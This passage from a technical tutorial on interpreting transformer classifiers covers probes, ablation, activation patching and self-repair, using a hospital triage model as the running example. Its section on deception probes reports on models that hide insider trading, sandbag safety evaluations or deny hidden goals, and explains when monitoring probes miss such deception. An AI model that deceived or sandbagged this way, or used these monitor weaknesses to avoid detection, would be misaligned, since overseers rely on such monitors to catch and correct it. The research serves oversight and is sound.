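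Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model. Its accuracy recovered to about 97% after either of the precise methods and to 92% after the original one. This check is worth copying, because a model that recovers fully has probably lost little besides the property being removed.

Even with the precise methods, removing gender from a hospital model's activations may also remove information about pregnancy, and either loss could change a label. Both methods also remove only what a linear probe can read, so later layers might still use other traces of the property. Patching, which replaces activations, and steering, which shifts them, can also test whether the model uses what a probe has found.

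### Probes for deception and misuse

Safety researchers use probes to monitor models for behaviour that the text alone may not reveal. Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the model has already produced. Much of the recent work builds on a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain how that probe works. The researchers took simple factual statements and wrote each into a model's response twice, once after telling the model to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive. They trained a logistic regression to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true. The probe achieved AUCs above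 0.96 on quite different tests, in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

A monitor also needs a threshold for flagging responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the published code. The method scores a response by averaging the scores of its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold corrected, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

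Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high if deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe with the corrected detection rate would flag about 73 of them, along with 999 honest responses, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct. AUC doesn't show this problem because it measures only how well a probe ranks responses and doesn't depend on a threshold.

It also matters which model the activations come from. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect misleading reports by AI agents, but replayed the agents' transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations. Such a probe can show what GLM represented as it read a misleading report, but not what the model that wrote the report represented.

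The 2025 design transferred poorly when Natarajan and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 9B with ten deception datasets. Its average AUC was 0.689. On one dataset, in which models contradict facts they have learned, the AUC was 0.374, so the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the information was clearly readable, but the 2025 design relied on the wrong pattern.

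The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation between 2,000 probes, while the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average AUC to 0.797, although the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. They recommend deciding which kind of deception matters and training a probe for it.

Earlier probes had similar trouble. *Still no lie detector for language models* found that two methods for reading a model's beliefs failed to generalise in very basic ways. According to Natarajan and colleagues, one of the probes misclassified negated versions of its own training statements, which would be a serious fault in a probe meant to read "denies chest pain". Other detectors also generalise poorly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language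 models to classify lies and reached an AUC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. About a quarter of their original labels changed on a second check, so some of the detectors' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

Cooney and colleagues ran a harder test on 13 models trained to hide a behaviour or belief and deny it when asked. They discarded any response whose written reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, with chance at 50%. The 2025 design scored 85% on models told to lie but only 52% on these models. Its AUC was still 0.75, so part of the failure came from a threshold that no longer suited the model. A probe trained on the model's answers to "did you lie?" reached 65%.

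Results improved later in 2026 with larger probes and more data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), working at the research organisation FAR.AI, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts. In each deceptive transcript, a model contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. Some of their probes combine information from many tokens and layers. The researchers tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions.

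The probes also worked on most of the eight models with a hidden goal. Their AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, but only 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not have believed it had the goal. A much simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and a denial, had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, so it is worth trying first. The researchers warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use. They set their 1% thresholds on the test data, so detection in practice could be lower than they report.

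Another approach is to simplify the activations before training the probe. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes transfer better between datasets when they read only the main directions that distinguish the personas a model can adopt.

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave fewer errors than either method alone, though the uncertainty in this result was large. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

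Newer misuse probes monitor a model's activations as it writes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) presents a small recurrent network that scores every token, so it can raise an alarm mid-response. These scores could also help someone explaining an output to locate where the activations began to look harmful.

### When an attention map needs a probe

A probe is most useful alongside an attention map when the claim concerns information that no single word carries. Protected attributes such as gender are the clearest case. Cooney and colleagues experimented with some models trained to assume that every user was female and others trained to assume that every user was male. A model of the first kind used feminine forms when translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The English sentence contains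 no gendered word for a map to highlight. A probe trained on conversations in which users state their gender could test whether the model also represents the user's gender here. Cooney and colleagues probed for lying, not gender, so their results don't show how well this would work.

For the hospital's model, a practitioner could remove names, pronouns and other gendered words from a set of notes, then train a probe on the model's activations to predict each patient's recorded gender. If the probe succeeds, the activations still contain information about gender, so light shading on "she" doesn't rule out that the model uses it. The practitioner should also train a simple classifier on the remaining words. If the classifier does equally well, the probe itself may have learned to infer gender from the diagnoses, and its success doesn't show that the model has done so. In either case, finding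 out whether gender affects the label requires an intervention.

Not every attention map needs a probe. A removal test is enough if the claim is only that deleting "denies" changed the label. Training a probe requires the model's internal activations, so someone who has only a text interface would have to ask the supplier to train one.

A probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the information is absent. The practitioner may have chosen the wrong layer or position, used too few examples, or missed a property that only a nonlinear probe can detect. How a probe combines tokens can matter just as much. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of cyberattack requests in short prompts, but 99% of those buried in very long prompts of computer code. Their chosen probe, which uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, missed only 3% of the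 requests in the long prompts. Someone using only the averaging probe could easily have concluded that the model held no information about the attacks.

The information may also be present only in some situations. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. At a 2% false-alarm rate, their probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers. The model denied the goal in the same way to users who appeared to be on the free tier, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials, so an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have missed almost all of them.

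A negative result is more convincing if the same kind of probe, trained on the same amount of data, can find something known to be there. For the hospital, that could be the patient's age group in notes that state an age. The report should then give the limits of the search, as in "A linear probe on layer 20, trained on 2,000 notes, predicted gender no better than chance." The evidence can support this claim, which is much narrower than saying the model holds no information about the patient's gender.

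## Intervening inside the model to test what a head does

To find out whether a head that draws heavily on "denies" affected the label "not urgent", a practitioner has to change the head, or the information it uses, while the model runs.

Three interventions are common. The easiest is to switch off a head. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, so it requires a well-matched pair of texts. Scaling an internal feature takes the most work because researchers must first find the model's features. They can also change attention weights directly, as Dangal and Shakya did for function words.

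### Switching off a head

Researchers switch off, or ablate, a head by replacing its output with zeros, its average output over many texts, or its output on an unrelated text. If this shrinks the lead of "not urgent" over "urgent" much more than ablating randomly chosen heads does, the head probably contributed to the "not urgent" label.

Zeros seem like the neutral choice, but they can do more than remove information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every replacement on one scale, using a pair of texts with opposite answers:

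λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the component's activations on the two texts, and Δ is its activation on the second text minus its activation on the first. Setting λ to 1 gives the normal activation, 0 gives the midpoint, and −1 gives the activation from the opposite text.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint m is 4 and the difference Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a λ of −2, so later layers receive a value further toward the false side than the false statement itself produces. Setting it to an average activation of 5 gives a λ of 0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place. Zeroing a component and setting it to its average can therefore be quite different tests, even though both may be described as switching it off.

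Switching off a head also affects the rest of the running vector. Before computing the output scores, the model divides this vector by a number proportional to its length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that removing a head often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the vector ends up larger. In one example, they tested a late head in a small model on the tokens where it most helped the correct prediction. The divisor shrank on 100% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, 99% when they used its average output and 91% when they used its output from another text.

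### Copying activations from one run into another

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching over ablation in most situations, because it changes one piece of information and leaves the rest alone. For the hospital note, a test could go as follows:

1. Choose two notes that differ in one respect, such as "Patient denies chest pain" and "Patient reports chest pain". They should have the same number of tokens, and the model should label them differently.
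2. Run the model on the "reports" note and save the head's output at every position.
3. Run the model on the "denies" note, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the result moves from "not urgent" towards "urgent".
5. Repeat the test with other heads for comparison.

The practitioner can also patch the head's output from the "denies" note into the "reports" run. The first direction tests whether the head's normal output was necessary for the label, and the second tests whether it was sufficient to restore the label.

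| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The "reports" output removes the label "not urgent" | The head's normal output was necessary for this note | Other components may be just as necessary |
| The "reports" output changes nothing | The model could do without this head's normal output | Another head may supply the same information |
| The "denies" output restores "not urgent" | The head's output was sufficient for this pair of notes | Other heads may also be sufficient, and this one may depend on earlier heads |
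| The "denies" output changes nothing | The head's output was not sufficient alone | The label may need several heads together |

Replacing a head and restoring it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. If two heads both carry the denial and either is enough, replacing one of them has no effect, but restoring one brings the label back. If the model needs both heads, replacing either removes the label, but restoring only one has no effect. Both tests are therefore worth running before dismissing a head.

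Patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two texts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of prompts about which country Angela Merkel or Joe Biden leads. Swapping the names can reveal the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognise a question about political leaders, because both prompts ask one. Similarly, a test with "denies" and "reports" can't find the heads that recognise chest pain as a symptom. The result also applies only to the kinds of text in the test.

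The choice of measurement also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda most trust the difference between the scores of two possible answers. Probabilities can mislead, because adding 2 to an answer's score might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. General damage to the model can also shift the score difference, so they advise checking each answer's score separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that using different metrics or altering the text in different ways can lead to different conclusions.

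### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head's query-key part decides where it looks and its value-output part decides what it copies, so a practitioner can test them separately. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, and leaving aside the division by √d, they are:

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

copied content = attention weight × W_OV x_k

The vector x_q is the running vector at the position the head is updating, and x_k is the running vector at a position it might draw on. W_QK combines the query and key matrices, and W_OV combines the value matrix and the final matrix.

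The two parts can together make wrong completions more likely. Elhage and colleagues describe heads in one-layer models that help complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Such a head attends to "keep" from either "in" or "at", and what it copies from "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

To test what a head copied from "denies", the practitioner can hold its attention weights fixed and replace only the value vector at that position with the one from "reports". To test why the head attended to that position, they can replace only the key vector and let the weights change. If only the first change affects the label, the content at that position mattered, but this key didn't determine whether the head attended to it.

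### Expanding an attention score into features

Even the key test doesn't show which information in the vectors produced a high score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to find out at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each running vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called features, which people label by reading the texts where each one is active:

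x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + e

Each d is a feature's direction and each f is its strength in this vector. The constant b is the same for every vector, and e is the error, the part that the features fail to reconstruct. Substituting this sum for both vectors in the attention score gives:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(q) fⱼ(k) dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ + terms that involve b or e

Each term in the double sum pairs a feature at the query position with one at the key position. Suppose the final position of the hospital note has the feature "about to give a label" with strength 2, and "denies" has the features "absent symptom" with strength 3 and "verb" with strength 1. If W_QK has a value of 0.5 for pairing "about to give a label" with "absent symptom" and 0.1 for pairing it with "verb", the two pairs add 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 and 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the score. If the constant and error terms add 0.8, the total is 4.0, and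 three-quarters of it comes from the pair "about to give a label" and "absent symptom".

### The "Aunt Sally" example

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". An attention map can show that some heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally", but not why they attended to that word rather than the others.

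The expansion revealed two reasons. These heads attended to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The word "Sally" doesn't itself identify an aunt, but Kamath and colleagues traced this information to other heads, which had drawn on the first "Aunt" while updating the vector at "Sally". Features for a first name at "Sally" matched features for a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the word before it.

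To test this account, they scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". Scaling one feature changes a vector as follows:

x′ = x + (s − 1) f d

When the scaling factor s is 1, the vector stays the same. At 0 it loses the feature, and at a negative value the feature points the opposite way. The researchers changed only the input to the query-key part of selected heads. As they scaled the features down, the model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. Since the value-output part still received the original vector, this is good evidence that the features helped the heads find the name.

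The test required changing between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that other heads started attending to "Sally" when the selected ones stopped. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

A single score can also have several causes. When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", the heads matched "Mary" with the token after the earlier "Mary", and independently matched features for the names of aunts and uncles. An explanation that mentioned only one match would be incomplete.

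### Other tests of why a head attends

The same method showed that attention between two words can mean opposite things in different heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the colour word to "banana" when the colour was right, and another group did so when it was wrong. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries, attention shifted from the first group to the second and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

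*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) studies open models without needing a sparse autoencoder. It compares query-key pairs that match in one respect with pairs that don't, to find the directions that carry the match. In Llama 3.1 8B, it examines heads that pick out the items in a list that belong to a named category, such as fruits. Swapping the category part of two keys moved much of the attention from one item to the other, for example from a fruit to an animal. Swapping random directions moved far less. Some attention stayed where it was even after the category swap, so the category directions were only part of the explanation.

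Lee and colleagues can also calculate how much of a score their chosen features leave unexplained, which is useful to report beside an attention map. But the researcher has to choose in advance which features to look for.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. They suggest that this helps explain why researchers often have to amplify a feature enormously to change a model's behaviour. Such large changes may push the model far outside its normal range. A practitioner should therefore try several strengths, and scale an unrelated feature by the same amounts as a baseline.

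### One head, several roles

A head that does one thing in a test may do something else in other texts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present an Anthropic tool for browsing a head's behaviour across a large collection of texts. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was already known for helping to measure the width of a line of text. The tool showed that it had three unrelated behaviours:

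- At a line break, it looks back to an earlier line break.
- In a word that the model splits into several tokens, it looks back to an earlier piece, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- In a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776", it looks back from the second piece to the first.

The description of the third behaviour was too broad. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in this way, and the examples included no exceptions. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Finding the limits of a rule suggested by examples may require a systematic test like this one.

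Another head had seemed to select the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It appeared to find whatever content the model was about to repeat, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is a single general behaviour, but they have checked only a handful of examples and are not fully convinced.

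A third head mostly attended between places, people and teams, without an obvious pattern. To investigate, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. If the head ranked the cities at random, this would happen 20% of the time.

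The head seems to avoid a country's own cities, which leaves the foreign city with the most attention. The country's query vector tended to point away from the key vectors of its own cities, with an average cosine of −0.47, and was nearly unrelated to those of other cities (0.01). But this rule didn't explain many of the head's examples in ordinary text.

One of those examples, from a text about a trip to Zambia, was especially puzzling. At "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", the head gave 0.87 of its attention to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. An earlier head had used the name of a Zambian nonprofit to write information about Zambia into the vector at "a". The later head was responding to this information, which a reader can't see from the word "a".

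The explanation is convincing but incomplete. With the names of 51 other African countries, the median weight on "a" was 0.27. This is well above the weight for Zambia, as the explanation predicts, but far below the 0.87 for Ivory Coast, so something else must have made that weight so high.

Example texts are a particularly poor guide to what a head suppresses. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a feature that predicts "English" after the name of a Canadian city and the word "speaks", unless the city is Montreal. Collecting texts where the feature is active would never reveal this exception. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, they found such suppression rules for more than a quarter of the features they examined.

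A head that carries the denial in "Patient denies chest pain" may do something different in the next note, so calling it "the negation head" would claim too much. Before giving it a general role, the practitioner should look at its strongest examples in varied texts and test the proposed rule on new examples. If no rule fits, *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* lists three possibilities: the head has several roles, it does one part of a job shared among heads, or the analyst has divided up the model incorrectly.

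### Self-repair and misleading null results

When someone switches off a head, later parts of the model can compensate, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed it when they removed whole attention layers, and named it after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Rushing and Nanda then found it for single heads in several families of models. They measure it as follows:

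self-repair = change in the output score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token. It usually made up for only part of the head's lost contribution, but removing the head sometimes raised the score.

Part of this effect occurs even if no other head changes its output. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, and removing a head that contributed 0.5 makes the divisor described earlier 2% smaller. The smaller divisor raises the remaining score by about 0.3, which offsets most of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

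When a head is removed, other heads can compensate for it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Three heads normally copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowered the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

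Testing heads one at a time in the normal model would miss most of these backups. Gong and colleagues instead measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and look for the heads whose effect grows most. This method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the normal model. In eight other models, the heads it selected filled gaps in an incomplete account of the model's behaviour better than random heads did. Simply choosing the next-strongest heads of the same type worked at least as well in three of the eight.

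Researchers disagree about whether backup heads are really a reserve that wakes up. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are always at work, and that their contribution depends on the strength of the main signal:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal on the scale described earlier, and "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on λ. If γ is negative, the contribution rises as the signal weakens, even though the component hasn't become active.

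They tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 internal directions that the main signal could reach, 68 responded to its strength, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three strengths also predicted the responses at new strengths fairly well. This supports the idea that the response is gradual rather than a sudden switch, although a slightly curved line might fit equally well. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups responded more strongly as more of the main heads were removed, which is consistent with a gradual response.

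Under both accounts, a null result from one head is weak evidence that the head was irrelevant. A practitioner can first compare the head's direct contribution with the change in the output when it is removed. If the head added 0.5 to the lead of "not urgent" but removing it lowered the lead by only 0.1, something probably compensated. The practitioner can then repeat the test with later heads and feed-forward networks frozen at their normal outputs, or remove the head together with likely backups. Removing random groups of heads of the same size gives a baseline, since removing enough heads will damage any answer.

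Self-repair is less of a problem for a clear positive result, because it usually makes an effect look smaller. Heimersheim and Nanda note that in McGrath and colleagues' experiments, self-repair restored about 70% of the lost effect. If the effect is large, the remaining 30% is usually still visible.

### What the methods can't yet explain

The feature expansion explains a score, but an attention weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions. A score of 4 gives "denies" a weight of 0.73 against a single competitor that scores 3, but only 0.12 against one that scores 6. Kamath and colleagues can expand the score at every position, but they still have to search the results by hand for the competitors that mattered. A rule such as "look at the diagnosis if there is one, otherwise at the symptom" would be easy to miss.

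Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the error term can contain an important step. Kamath and colleagues studied a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War and found that heads located the answer through a "correct answer" feature. They couldn't fully trace how the model determined which answer was correct, because much of the information from other positions fell into the error terms. If the constant and error terms make up most of an attention score, the labelled features don't explain it.

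All of these tests need access to the model's internals, and usually its weights. Anthropic could run its studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku because it owns the model. Outsiders can use a HeadVis demonstration to browse some of that model's heads and every head of the open model Gemma 3 1B. The public version doesn't let users enter their own text, which Luger and colleagues did for the foreign-city test, or search for the heads that connect two chosen positions, which they did to find the source of the information at "a". Anyone repeating those tests would have to build these functions.

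A hospital that runs an open model can do the ablation and patching tests with ordinary research software, but it can break attention scores down into features only if someone has trained a sparse autoencoder for that model. If the model's supplier keeps the weights private, the hospital can ask the supplier to run a specific test, such as patching the named heads in both directions on 50 pairs of notes, with randomly chosen heads for comparison.

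## Weighing the evidence together and writing it up

Someone who has run several of these tests on one decision has to combine the results, which may conflict, and write down what conclusions they support. A hypothetical example shows how this can work.

### The ward header: an invented case

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to score nurses' notes from 0 to 1 for the risk that a patient will deteriorate. Like BERT, the classifier has 12 layers of 12 heads, and it computes its score at a special classification token. It scores one note 0.82, and a doctor asks why. The note begins with a form header naming Ward 7 and mentions a fever. The table shows the hospital's evidence, all invented for this example.

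| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Attention from the classification token, averaged over all heads and layers | 0.46 on a separator token, 0.14 on "fever", 0.03 on the header |
| Integrated gradients | The header ranks first |
| Deleting the header | The score falls to 0.41, a larger fall than for 48 of 50 random deletions of equal length |
| Substituting Ward 3's header | The score falls to 0.45 |
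| A probe for the ward, at the classification token | 94% accuracy on new notes, 52% on a control task |
| Patching the header's activations from the Ward 3 run, in layer 6 | The score falls to 0.47 |

Anyone who saw only the map would probably attribute the high risk score to the fever. Many tools would hide the separator and rescale the other weights, raising "fever" to 0.26 and the header to only 0.06. A fever is also a sensible reason for a high score, so nothing would prompt the doctor to look further.

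Integrated gradients gives the first reason to doubt the attention map and identifies a candidate to test. However, its ranking depends on a baseline and doesn't show what the score would be with a different header.

Deleting the header halves the score. Two of the 50 random deletions lowered the score at least as much, so the p-value is 3/51, or about 0.06. The hospital should check what those two deletions removed, because another phrase may matter too. The training data may also have contained no forms without a header, so part of the drop could come from the input being unfamiliar.

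Substituting Ward 3's header avoids that objection because the note still reads normally. The score falls by 0.37, nearly as much as with deletion, so most of the effect depends on which ward the header names. This result compares only two wards, and the others need testing too.

The probe shows that information about the ward is present where the model computes its score. Other words, such as mentions of wounds on a surgical ward, could also reveal the ward, so the hospital should test the probe on notes without headers too.

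Patching the header's positions in layer 6 lowered the score by 0.35, about 95% of the effect of substituting the header itself. So nearly all the information that mattered was still at those positions in layer 6, and later layers read it from there. An average attention of 0.03 is compatible with this, because the average would be about 0.03 if four of the 144 heads gave the header all their weight and the rest gave it none.

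These results don't rule out that "fever" affects the score, because nobody has deleted or replaced the word. They also don't settle whether the model should use the ward, since patients in intensive care are at higher risk. But if the hospital acts on scores above 0.5, the same note would trigger a response on Ward 7 and not on Ward 3.

The hospital could test whether integrated gradients would catch such a header in other notes by planting one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a protocol in which researchers add a known shortcut to the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether an attribution method ranks it near the top.

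Formatting does appear in explanations of real clinical text. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 467 discharge summaries to predict long hospital stays, then explained 20 of its predictions with LIME. The top tokens included underscores, numbers and words such as "no" and "and". After they filtered these out, the list looked much more medical, with words such as "pain" and "cystoscopy".

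Miok and colleagues treat the discarded tokens as uninformative, though they acknowledge that filtering can remove expressions that matter in context. As the ward header shows, a filter that makes an explanation look more medical could hide the token that drove the score. It could also remove "no", which can reverse the meaning of a clinical phrase.

They also found that deleting the top one or two tokens usually caused a sharp fall in confidence, while tokens after the third or fourth made little difference, so a list of ten highlighted words would overstate how many mattered. In another test, they masked random words in an artificial note 500 times, and 86 of the resulting fragments still scored above 0.75 for a long stay. This result is another reason to test with substitution as well as deletion.

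### What each pattern of results supports

| Pattern | What the report may claim | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The map highlights a phrase, and removing it changes the output more than random removals do | The phrase influenced this output | That attention carried the effect, or that the phrase matters in other texts |
| The map highlights a phrase, but removing it has no clear effect | The heads attended to the phrase | That it drove the output, or that it was irrelevant, since other text may carry the same information |
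| The map barely shades a phrase, but deletion and substitution both change the output | The phrase influenced this output, and the map missed it | That nothing else mattered |
| Deletion and substitution give different answers | The effect depends on the removal method | A single verdict on whether the phrase mattered |
| Attribution methods conflict | Only the effects that removal tests confirm | That the majority of methods is right |
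| A probe succeeds, but interventions have no effect | The information is present | That the model used it here, or that it never does |
| A probe succeeds, and patching changes the output | The model used something in those activations that differs between the two texts | That it used only the property the probe detects |
| Only the map is available | Where the heads put their weight | Any reason for the output |

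Liu, Le and Chua (2026), in *3DICE*, tested a model that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein. For pairs that do bind, masking the most attended parts of the drug or the protein weakened the prediction more than masking random parts. The attention map therefore highlighted parts that the model used. But it highlighted similar regions of the protein for pairs that don't bind, so it couldn't show why the model predicted binding for some pairs and not others.

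**When attribution methods conflict.** Suppose LIME had ranked "fever" first in the ward case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites research that found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods explaining the same prediction, so a conflict like this would be unremarkable. It recommends ruling out simpler causes before calling it a real disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same number and use the same units. If LIME scores "Ward" and "7" separately, the header's credit may be split between them.
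2. Compare how the methods treat missing text. Integrated gradients would give the header a score of zero if the baseline contained the same header.
3. Rerun each method with more samples or steps to see whether its ranking settles.

A method may also favour certain words or positions regardless of what the model does. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six methods on two BERT-based classifiers, and the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased. The hospital could test for this by moving the header to the end of the note. If the model's score stays the same but the header drops in the method's ranking, the method is probably responding to position.

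An outlier can still be right, as integrated gradients would be here. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining several methods by majority vote or a weighted sum to reduce such discrepancies, but in the ward case a vote might well have chosen "fever". *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) raises a related objection. If one method suggests that a model's explanations are stable and another suggests they aren't, a combined score doesn't show which conclusion should decide whether to deploy the model. Deletion and substitution are better ways to choose between methods.

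Only the attention map may be available if a supplier has retired the model that made a disputed decision. The report can then describe the attention weights, but it can't give a reason for the score. If the model still runs, even behind an interface that returns only a score, the hospital can resubmit the note with another ward's header to see whether the score changes.

### How a sepsis study read a partial disagreement

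Researchers who compare attention with another method often have to interpret mixed results. In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict sepsis up to six hours before its recorded onset. Their best model combined a convolutional network with a transformer. They ranked its clinical variables using both SHAP and attention.

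SHAP and attention both emphasised heart rate, mean arterial pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate. They partly differed on glucose, white blood cell count, respiratory rate and temperature. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues consider the two methods complementary, because SHAP estimates contributions to the output while attention reflects how the transformer weighs information internally. In their view, agreement strengthens the interpretation, but disagreement doesn't mean the model has failed. They also warn against treating attention as causal evidence.

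The researchers are right that SHAP and attention needn't agree. But if agreement supports the attention scores and disagreement only shows that the two methods are complementary, no result could count against the scores. To show that attention adds something, the researchers would need a test that it could fail, such as masking the variables with the highest attention scores and comparing the effect with random masking. They don't report such a test, or how strongly the SHAP and attention rankings correlate.

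The published attention scores also can't fully support the comparison. They cover only six of the dataset's 40 variables, yet they sum to 1. Glucose and white blood cell count are not among the six, so readers can't check the claimed disagreement about them.

A more basic problem is that it's unclear what the attention weights refer to. One passage describes each token as a four-hour block that combines the measurements from that period, while another describes each token as a single clinical variable. If the first description is correct, a weight on a token can't be assigned to an individual variable such as heart rate or lactate.

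The researchers report that explanations were stable when they changed the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for SHAP and an alignment of 0.88 for attention. These figures measure how consistent each method is with itself, and a map can be consistent but wrong.

Removing the transformer blocks lowered the model's F1 score only from 0.454 to 0.442, which is within the full model's confidence interval of 0.435 to 0.475. The part of the model that the attention scores describe may therefore have contributed little.

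Taparugssanagorn and colleagues suggest that vital signs receive more attention than laboratory values because staff record them more often. This is plausible, and they could easily test it by thinning out the heart-rate readings until they are as sparse as the lactate results and checking whether attention to heart rate falls. Until someone does this, the disagreement is better described as unexplained than as complementary.

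Reporting the size of the agreement would have helped. In *FUSION-AD*, a system for assessing Alzheimer's risk, the rank correlation between SHAP and attention was 0.71, and the two methods shared four of their top five features. The researchers took this as evidence that the main predictors were not artefacts of one method, which is reasonable, although two methods can share an error.

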